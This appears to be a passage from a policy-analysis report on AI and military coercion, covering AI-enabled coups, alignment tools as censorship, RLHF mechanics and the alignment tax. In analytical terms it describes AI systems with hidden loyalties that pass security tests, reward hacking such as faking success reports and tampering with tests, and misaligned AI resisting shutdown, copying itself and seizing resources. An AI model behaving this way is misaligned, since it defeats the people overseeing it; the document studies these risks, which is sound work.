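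*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a country's leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters to seize power. The heads of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass their security tests and later serve whoever had planted the loyalties. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman ability in planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The paper argues that a very small group could carry out such a coup, even in an established democracy.

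*The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that whoever controlled a superintelligent system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the same country. It argues that such a system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

No government has yet replaced its army with AI, so these are arguments about what could happen. They apply to foreign threats because a government that can ignore objections from its own ranks can use force more easily. It may also lose fewer soldiers, and scholars have often argued that the public's dislike of casualties makes strong states' threats less believable. With fewer objections and casualties to worry about, the government is more likely to order the use of force, which raises p.

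However, if force is easier to use, it is also easier to attack a neighbour that has complied. The neighbour may have counted on the other side's officers to resist an unjustified attack, and obedient AI would remove that protection. Threats may also be less convincing when they are easy to carry out. Cebul and colleagues cite Chamberlain's argument that a very powerful state reveals little about its resolve when it makes threats it could carry out with almost no sacrifice.

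### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

A government that uses force may also face protests from its citizens once they learn what it is doing. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for aligning AI can help governments control what people learn. Developers who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold the history of a massacre.

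They describe three stages at which developers can control a model. Before training, developers can filter the data. This is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot recall an event that its data never mentioned. After this training, they can use RLHF or written guidelines to change how the model responds. This costs less and lasts, although other people may be able to train the change away. When the model is in use, they can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, or filter its answers as it produces them. These controls are cheap and quick but leave the model's underlying knowledge unchanged.

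Much of the evidence comes from China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers also have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread without any order, through training data. Some Western models give more limited answers on sensitive subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship has shaped the text available for training.

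Private owners can use the same tools. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which suggests that clumsy control creates problems for the person exercising it. A more precise method would be more useful to censors as well as to safety teams.

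The evidence shows that governments and companies try to steer models and sometimes succeed, but not how far this changes citizens' opinions. Ball and Hackemann do not discuss threats of war. If censorship did keep people from learning how much a war was harming them, a government would lose less support by carrying out a threat. But censorship could also weaken threats. Many scholars think that leaders lose support at home when they back down in public, which gives foreigners a reason to take their threats seriously. A government that controls the news could hide its retreat, so it would have less to lose by bluffing.

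Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning foreign models, as China has done. They also report the view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people under repressive governments. On this view, a jailbreak protects citizens somewhat as a soldier's refusal to obey does, and more robust alignment would remove that protection. They still oppose halting alignment work, because poorly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do far more damage.

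### Coercion with poorly controlled AI

A government may not need full control to frighten its neighbours. In an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the government making the threat does not fully control whether the harm occurs. Few people would believe that a government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a radar station, but they might well believe that a crisis over the station could escalate beyond the government's control.

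This kind of competition in risk is called brinkmanship, a word that, according to Arms Control Wonk (2017), Adlai Stevenson coined after the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of going "to the brink". Schelling also thought that a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable could help a state whose commitments were unclear, much as a few randomly placed booby traps can protect an unfenced field.

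By this logic, an AI that might escalate on its own could be useful in a crisis. Suppose the neighbour puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 5%, but thinks the AI would raise the chance of harm to 25% while the crisis lasts. If compliance returned the risk to 5%, the government could support demands of up to 20 when H is 100, whereas it could support none without the AI.

A poorly controlled AI can make a threat believable even when the government does not seem willing to attack, but it cannot assure the neighbour that giving way will reduce the danger. If the AI is 25% likely to attack whatever the neighbour does, giving way does not make the neighbour safer, so the threat gives the government no leverage. The government therefore needs enough control over the AI to end the danger once the neighbour gives way, even if it does not control every step before then. The government also shares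 the risk, because it may face retaliation for an attack it did not order.

Obedience also limits how effective a threat can be, because the government can still back out. Schelling observed that nations sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds when the time comes to act. An intent-aligned system does what its government currently wants, so it stands down if the government changes its mind. To make a threat irrevocable, the government would have to build a system that ignored its later orders. The government would then be unable to spare a neighbour that complied too late or a city that surrendered while the bombers were in the air.

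### Resistance and coalitions

Targets can also make a threat less effective. *Coercion Theory* (2020) describes how North Vietnam put pressure on the United States in return during the 1960s by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. A neighbour threatened with an AI-run blackout might disperse its generators, hack back or threaten the government's shipping. Some of these measures reduce H, while others make the government less likely to order the blackout.

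Severe pressure can also provoke an attack. In 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which had relied on them for about 80% of its oil. Japan offered concessions, but the United States responded with further demands. Pauly argues that Japanese leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, so they chose a war against a much stronger opponent. In terms of the condition, H was enormous, but Japan's leaders saw almost no difference between p and q.

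A government also cannot safely demand everything that the condition appears to allow, because it does not know exactly how much its neighbour would lose by complying. In the example, the limit is 85. If the government makes a demand that it thinks would lose the neighbour 80, but the true loss is 90, the neighbour will resist. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the general trade-off, in which larger demands carry a greater risk of war.

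Other countries may join the target if they expect to be next. Otto von Bismarck tried to prevent this after Germany's victories over Austria and France. He took no Austrian territory and built a network of treaties to show that Germany was satisfied with what it had. According to Cebul and colleagues, this restraint delayed an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. A state with a new advantage in AI would face the same problem, and its rivals could share computing power and technology as well as troops.

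Rival states may act before the leading state gains an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that such attacks could start a war between great powers. If sabotage worked, the leading state might never get the obedient system it had hoped to use in bargaining. It might also be more careful about the demands it made using the systems it already had.

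### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence limits what even a perfectly controlled AI can achieve against a nuclear-armed target. Suppose the AI would certainly carry out an attack if ordered, but fear of nuclear retaliation makes the government only 10% likely to give the order. If q is 5% and H is 100, the condition holds only for demands of 5 or less. Schelling noted in a 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* that in five or six wars, one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. The Soviet Union lost its war in Afghanistan without using them.

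Nuclear weapons protect a state best against threats to its survival. A government might doubt that its neighbour would start a nuclear war over a blackout in a few districts, so threats of limited harm could still work. To demand far more, such as disarmament or territory, it would probably need a way to prevent retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might provide one by finding nuclear submarines, locating mobile launchers or running a missile defence that could stop a counterattack.

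These would be gains in capability, and an AI needs more than obedience to find a submarine. But a government planning to disarm its opponent would also need very high reliability. If it attacked 200 launchers with an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all.

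## Are alignment techniques such as RLHF also capability gains?

The third premise in the case for fearing a rival's obedient AI is that training a model to obey also makes it more capable. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as a capability gain.

Suppose the missile-command model begins as a plain language model, trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. When an officer asks for a plan to disperse the launchers, it writes a good one once in a hundred attempts and otherwise produces rambling text about missiles. After further training, it writes a good plan almost every time. Researchers call this elicitation, getting a model to use abilities it already has. The training may also raise the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though this can happen simply because the model now answers the question it was asked. Or the training may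 create a new ability, such as timing the launchers' movements to avoid spy satellites, which the original model could not have done in any practical number of attempts.

There is strong evidence that RLHF helps elicit abilities a model already has. The evidence that it raises test scores is mixed and comes mainly from large models, and there is little evidence that human ratings create new abilities.

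### How RLHF works

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version for general-purpose language models. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a basic language model, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

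1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. **Reward model.** A separate network learned from these pairs to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
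4. **Policy optimisation.** The assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needed no new human ratings.

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

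P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The fit cannot be perfect, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### The objective

In the last stage, the training looks for the model π that maximises

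E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score of the model's answers. In the second term, π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from π₀. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

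Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. InstructGPT's main version was also trained with a third term, which rewarded it for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives the exact solution to the two-term problem. In the best model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. High-scoring answers become more likely, but how likely they become still depends on the probability the original model gave them.

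Suppose a good dispersal plan scores 1 and rambling scores 0. The table shows how often the best model writes a good plan after training.

| | The starting model writes a good plan once in 100 attempts | The starting model writes one once in a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 2.7% | 0.0000003% |
| **β = 0.2** | 60% | 0.00001% |
| **β = 0.1** | 99.6% | 0.002% |

With β at 0.2, the model stops at 60% because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 60%, the average reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. At 100%, the reward would be 1 and the penalty 0.92, which would leave 0.08.

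The same training that makes a rare plan routine has little effect on a plan that the starting model almost never produces. In practice, that effect is even smaller than the table suggests, because the algorithm can reward only answers that the model produces during training, and a plan that turns up once in a billion attempts might never appear.

### Whose preferences the training rewards

The objective does not specify whose preferences count; they enter only through the ratings used to train r. If every contractor had reversed every choice, the same procedure would have learned the same scores with the opposite sign, and InstructGPT would have moved towards the answers the contractors actually liked least.

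*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one group of workers picked the more helpful of two answers. Another group provoked the model and picked the more harmful answer, so that the training could steer away from it. A reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A single reward model trained on both sets of ratings learned to judge both qualities.

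Ouyang and colleagues disclosed whose preferences they had used to align InstructGPT. The contractors who labeled the training data were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

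A defence ministry could use RLHF with its own officers as raters and have them reward sound target lists. It would need classified examples and raters who could recognise a sound list, but not a different algorithm.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI tested InstructGPT by asking contractors to compare its answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data had been excluded from training. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

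The smaller model did not have more knowledge than GPT-3. More than half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked. In one example the researchers picked out, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. GPT-3 could produce fluent French, but it continued the text of the request instead of carrying it out.

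Another comparison suggests that at least part of the gain was elicitation. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, InstructGPT's share of the preferences fell from 85% to 71%. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so they can only draw out what the model can already do. The remaining gap doesn't prove that InstructGPT had new abilities, since a better prompt might have closed more of it.

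InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on some measures of accuracy. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its first version did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The term covers any loss of performance, time or money from aligning a system, and the tax is negative if alignment improves performance.

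OpenAI reduced the tax by adding the term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text. The contractors liked the answers as much as before. InstructGPT now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, though it still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

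Aligning the largest model through imitation and reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. A government with a powerful but unhelpful model might reach the same conclusion.

### Anthropic's alignment bonus

Anthropic found that the alignment tax depended on the size of the model. Its 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) reported that simple alignment methods helped larger models more and did not harm their performance. In 2022, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of many sizes and tested them on general knowledge, school science and common sense. The smallest models did much worse after RLHF, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights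 improved on every test except a trivia quiz.

These improvements appeared when the models had to answer without worked examples. When the prompt included a few examples, the large RLHF models did only as well as those without RLHF. The knowledge needed for the higher scores was therefore largely there before RLHF, and the training mainly removed the need for a careful prompt.

RLHF based on ratings of ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had already trained on computer code. The researchers thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions in general. This kind of transfer would be valuable to the missile command, because officers who rated the model's written briefings might also get better software from it, even if they didn't know enough about software to rate it.

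Model size does not fully explain the alignment tax. RLHF initially lowered InstructGPT's score on HellaSwag, while Anthropic's smaller 52-billion-weight model improved on the same test without the extra training term OpenAI used. The two companies used different data and training recipes, so the tax at one company is weak evidence of the tax at another. Both studies are also dated, with models that were tiny by 2026 standards, and Bai and colleagues themselves warned against extrapolating from small models to large ones.

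### How far safety tests measure capability

Alignment and capability may be as hard to separate in tests as in training. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable. They gave each of several dozen models a capability score based on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. This single score captured about 70% of the variation among chat models on those tests. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

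A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
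| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly how much people like a model's answers, which is also what RLHF rewards. People like competent answers, so both benchmarks largely track capability. Some of the best plain models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

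The correlations do not show that alignment training makes models more capable, because they compare different models. A developer can raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model on more data, without any new alignment method.

The sycophancy result matters most for obedience. The more capable models in this group were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A general who thinks the launchers are well hidden needs a model that will disagree if they are easy to find. At least on this measure, greater capability did not bring the kind of alignment a commander would want. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since.

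### Can rewards create new abilities?

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes how developers now combine demonstrations and human preferences with feedback from the model's interactions and rewards that a computer can check. Training on checkable rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model might earn a reward if its program passes a set of tests or its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLVR can use the same kind of objective as RLHF, but it rewards success at a task instead of a person's approval, so gains from RLVR are weak evidence about what alignment training does.

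Even RLVR often draws out existing abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models often caught up when given enough attempts.

Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. This 55-percentage-point lead almost disappears if each model gets 100 independent attempts, because the original model then has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once.

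In other 2025 experiments, reinforcement learning did teach a model something new. Researchers built tasks from skills the model already had, but kept it from seeing those skills used together. The model learned to combine them and could use the combinations on other tasks. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that the effect of such training depends on what the model could do beforehand.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that RLVR mostly sharpens lines of reasoning that a model already has, although prolonged training can extend them. It also describes a model that learned mathematics only from error-free solutions and so never learned to correct a mistake. Later fine-tuning could teach it to do so only if that training lasted about as long as the original training.

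Li and Liu propose a practical test for telling elicitation from creation, based on what a language model can produce with a realistic number of attempts and amount of computing power. Without such a limit, one could say that a model can already write anything, because in theory it gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviour already within the limit more frequent, and creation if it brings new behaviour within the limit. Developers can create abilities by letting the model search for solutions, use tools or learn from a stronger model. The type of algorithm does not determine which kind of training it is. Plain imitation can create an ability if the demonstrations contain something the model could not have found, while reinforcement learning may only make familiar answers more common.

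How much the distinction matters to an adversary depends on the task. If a model is looking for a way into a computer network and its owner can rehearse safely, the owner can run it 100 times and keep an attempt that works. Elicitation saves computing power in that case but adds little that the owner could not already do. The missile command cannot disperse its launchers 100 times in the middle of an attack and keep the best result, so a rise in the success rate from 5% to 60% matters enormously.

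But better elicitation is close to what the first premise already claims, that obedience makes a capable AI usable as force. Counting it under the third premise as well would count the same danger twice. The third premise adds something separate only if alignment training creates new abilities or speeds up AI development more generally.

### When rewards teach cheating

Training on rewards can also make a model less obedient. The reward model only predicts what raters would say, and the raters see only what the model shows them. Suppose the missile command's raters judge the model by its written reports. They score a report that every launcher has arrived at 1, and an honest report that one has broken down at 0.4. If the model faked such reports of success 1% of the time before this training, the formula with β at 0.1 would raise the rate to about 80%, even as the training made the reports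 more fluent.

Bai and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score well on one reward model and used the other as an independent check. For roughly the first 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores rose largely together. After that, the reward model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the independent one did, because the assistant had begun to exploit that model's quirks. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

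Cruder rewards can fail more obviously. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from Christiano about an OpenAI model trained to write text with a positive mood. The model came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and steered every prompt towards one.

Checkable rewards have the same weakness when the check is incomplete. An agent can pass tests by writing a program that works or by tampering with the tests, and a reward for passing reinforces both. The cheating that Gray Swan and Vaid measured in 2026 fits this pattern, although neither isolated reward training as the cause. Reward training can therefore raise capability without making a model more obedient.

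### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

An alignment technique can speed up AI development without making any single model more capable. If it makes models pleasant enough to sell, the revenue pays for larger ones. Researchers debated this possibility after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked on it at OpenAI until 2021, defended that work in 2023. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution and seen where it failed. Many proposals for supervising stronger systems also need the same components, especially a reward learned from costly human judgements.

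He thought the harm was small. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so companies had other ways to build a good product, and they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. Holding it back might also have hidden how capable models already were, which would have made later progress more abrupt. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

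One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. The critic credited ChatGPT with roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed much of that to RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that the chat format was new, and that the product was easy to use.

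Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they compared figures. The critic put total annual investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that an extra $10 billion, or 2% to 5%, was plausible. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and they concern the whole product, of which RLHF was only a part.

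They mainly disagreed about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. A few weeks later Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot that behaved erratically and was apparently trained without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that companies could not build an assistant they could sell without RLHF. Others suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, and pointed to better-behaved models also trained without RLHF. The episode is weak evidence, because people were guessing at how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

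Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, sides with the critics. He argues that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch, which helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. In his view, later alignment techniques will also speed up the race by keeping ever more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments. He also expects militaries and intelligence agencies to build their own variants with fewer restraints.

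The dispute between Christiano and his critics about OpenAI in 2022 matters less to a rival state. If companies everywhere would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, an early start shifted the whole race by days or weeks and gave no country a lasting advantage. A technique that one government kept secret could give its country such an advantage.

### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, sees the link between alignment and capability as good news. It argues that developers will willingly adopt safety methods that also improve performance, and it calls this performance gain a negative alignment tax. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) makes this case to policymakers in Washington. He compares alignment to the F-16 fighter's light design, which military leaders saw as a handicap until the plane proved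 superior in combat. He points out that leading developers use RLHF because they cannot compete without it, and lists ten recent papers as further examples.

Several of the ten are ordinary methods for getting more correct answers. In one, a model generates many solutions to a planning problem, then combines and refines the best. Another marks each step of a mathematical solution right or wrong, and a third trains a model to criticise faulty solutions. These methods could help an obedient model and a disobedient one equally. If giving more correct answers made a model better aligned because users want them, a chess program would become more aligned whenever it won more games, and the claim that alignment improves capability would be true by definition. Christiano's definition avoids this because it depends only on what a system is trying to do.

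Other examples are more relevant. Aligner is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers to make them more helpful, honest and harmless. Another method averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which preserves most of its original abilities. That repair is useful, but it would be unnecessary if RLHF did not weaken those abilities. Rosenblatt accepts that not every alignment technique improves performance. He also has a stake in the argument, because he wants the government to fund the kind of research his company does.

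Critics of the idea point out that RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness, which makes a model more useful, and refusal of harmful requests, which removes some uses. They expect that capability would rise further if raters cared only about helpfulness. Anthropic's 2022 results fit this view. The company found a tension between the two aims, and the models it trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful answers.

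A government that wants a weapon can keep the helpfulness training and drop most of the refusals. Helpfulness training, the part of alignment with the lowest alignment tax, is then what worries its neighbours most. Rosenblatt's argument that alignment is a competitive advantage may persuade officials in Washington to fund it, but it could also alarm officials in Beijing.

### Ngo and Critch on the blurred line

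The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capability" are useful terms for describing AI systems but poor ones for classifying research. A discovery can have unforeseen effects, just as Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to a theory of all life. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are most serious, and therefore about which results help.

RLHF is only one of his examples. Models that criticise other models' work can catch misbehaviour and also clean up training data. In one study, such critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help engineers spot a hidden aim in the missile-command model and also get better plans out of it.

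Ngo still thinks some research is more deserving of the name "alignment" than other research. He asks whether it tries to prevent a model's worst behaviour rather than improve its average behaviour, and whether it explains how the model thinks. On the first criterion, he places RLHF between simply building larger models and defending models against deliberate attack. RLHF does poorly on the second because it changes what a model does without explaining why. By these criteria, we can't conclude much about the whole field from evidence about RLHF. A method for proving that the launcher model will never fire without an order might add almost nothing to its abilities, though it would make the command more willing to use the model.

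Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, goes further and argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use better control to ship products and build tools for their own engineers. A coding assistant that does what its users intend, for example, can help them build the next model. He also argues that any technical work can be dangerous depending on who uses it. An AI that always tells the truth can help someone build a dangerous system by answering their questions. Critch does not conclude that the research should stop, and he thinks faster development could sometimes make people safer. He wants researchers to consider who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. The same question matters when a state decides which safety research it could share with a rival.

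Critch may be right about the direction of the effect, but most progress in AI capability comes from sources other than alignment research. Faster chips, better training algorithms and new network designs have made models far more powerful without making them more likely to do what their principals want, so a rival that gave up alignment research could still make its AI more powerful.

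## Would adversaries be safer if the rival's AI were misaligned?

A rival could not rely on a powerful AI as a weapon if the AI did not obey it. That might reassure the rival's adversaries, but they would still face a powerful system that nobody controlled. They could not deter it by threatening the government that built it, and might not be able to stop it by any other means. The main objection to treating a rival's success at alignment as a threat is that a misaligned system could harm every country.

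### How a misaligned AI could harm every country

An AI can be dangerous without hating anyone. Suppose the missile command rewards its model for high readiness scores, and the model learns to pursue the score itself. A weak model might pad its reports, but a far stronger one might take over fuel supplies, computing power and communications well beyond the base, because these help keep the score high. Rendall and colleagues consider this kind of side effect the most important concern about superintelligence. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who flood an anthill without malice towards ants.

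Many researchers also argue that power, resources and survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. A capable system would therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It might copy itself across the internet, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power.

Rendall and colleagues also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping AI could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The neighbour might receive such an offer. If it refused, it would still have to worry that another country had accepted.

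People and a misaligned AI could also end up in a security dilemma. People might fear that the AI was about to gain an advantage over them, and the AI might predict that they would try to shut it down. Both would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Other writers have suggested that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. If so, the rival's AI might protect the neighbour by refusing an order to attack. But philosophers dispute whether all intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and an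 AI that reached them might still not act on them.

### Comparing the two dangers

The neighbour's preference depends on four quantities. Let s be the chance that the rival uses a controlled AI to subdue the neighbour, and S the neighbour's loss if that happens. Let m be the chance that an uncontrolled AI causes a disaster for everyone, and C the neighbour's loss in that disaster. The neighbour prefers the rival's AI to be controlled when:

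sS < mC

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.2, S is 60 and C is 100. The shared disaster is worse than defeat because a defeated country may one day recover its independence.

| | Disaster is 10% likely (m = 0.1) | Disaster is 30% likely (m = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss if the rival controls its AI (sS)** | 12 | 12 |
| **Expected loss if nobody controls it (mC)** | 10 | 30 |
| **What the neighbour prefers** | A misaligned AI | A controlled AI |

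The neighbour is better off with a controlled AI when m exceeds sS/C, which is 0.12 here. If m is 0.3, its expected loss is 18 higher with a misaligned AI than with a controlled one. If m is 0.1, its expected loss is only 2 higher with a controlled AI, so wrongly hoping for control is the smaller error. A neighbour that thought these two values of m equally likely would use their average, 0.2, and prefer control.

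### Hostility

When the rival is more hostile, s is higher, and the risk of disaster must be higher before the neighbour prefers control. The next table keeps C at 100 and varies the other side of the comparison.

| How the neighbour sees the rival | s | S | Control is better if m exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close ally | 0.01 | 60 | 0.6% |
| A competitor with uncertain aims | 0.2 | 60 | 12% |
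| An enemy that is likely to attack | 0.6 | 60 | 36% |
| A likely attacker whose rule would be as bad as the shared disaster | 0.6 | 100 | 60% |

A state's close ally has reason to want that state's AI under control if misalignment carries even a small risk of disaster, but an enemy that expects the state to attack might prefer misalignment even if it thought disaster quite likely.

If the neighbour has nuclear weapons, the rival's fear of retaliation lowers s, which favours control. If s falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the neighbour prefers control whenever m exceeds 3%. The weapons may do little to reduce m, because an AI that nobody controls may not care whether its country's cities survive.

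This advantage would disappear if the controlled AI could destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces before they could respond. Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the outcome is very hard to predict.

### Capability

More capable AI makes both dangers worse, because it gives a hostile government better means of subduing its neighbour and an uncontrolled system better means of causing a disaster. If greater capability doubled both sS and mC, the neighbour's preference would not change.

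But the two chances need not rise together. The chance s is the probability that the rival's government wants to subdue the neighbour, multiplied by the probability that its AI makes this possible. Greater capability can raise the second probability only as far as 1, so if the neighbour puts the first at 20%, s cannot exceed 20%. The chance m has no such limit, and may keep rising as systems become harder to supervise. On these assumptions, a neighbour has more reason to prefer that the rival's government control its AI as AI becomes more powerful.

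The argument weakens if power changes what the government wants. A rival with no plans to conquer anyone might form some once conquest looked easy, in which case s would rise along with m.

With weak AI, neither danger is severe, and most failures hurt the rival itself. The case for wanting a rival's AI to fail is therefore easier to make about today's systems than about a superintelligence.

### Beliefs about how hard alignment is

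The value of m depends on how likely an uncontrolled system is to seek power and how much harm it could do before anyone stopped it. Experts disagree widely about both. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

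Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will exterminate humanity at over 10%. That is close to the 12% at which the preference reversed, but Hubinger's estimate covers all AI developers and allows that alignment might succeed. The neighbour needs to know how dangerous one rival's AI would be if alignment had already failed.

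Governments may not share researchers' estimates. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A government that dismissed it would worry little about either danger. One that believed in AI's military power but not in the risk of losing control would set s high and m low, so it would have the most to fear from a rival's success at alignment.

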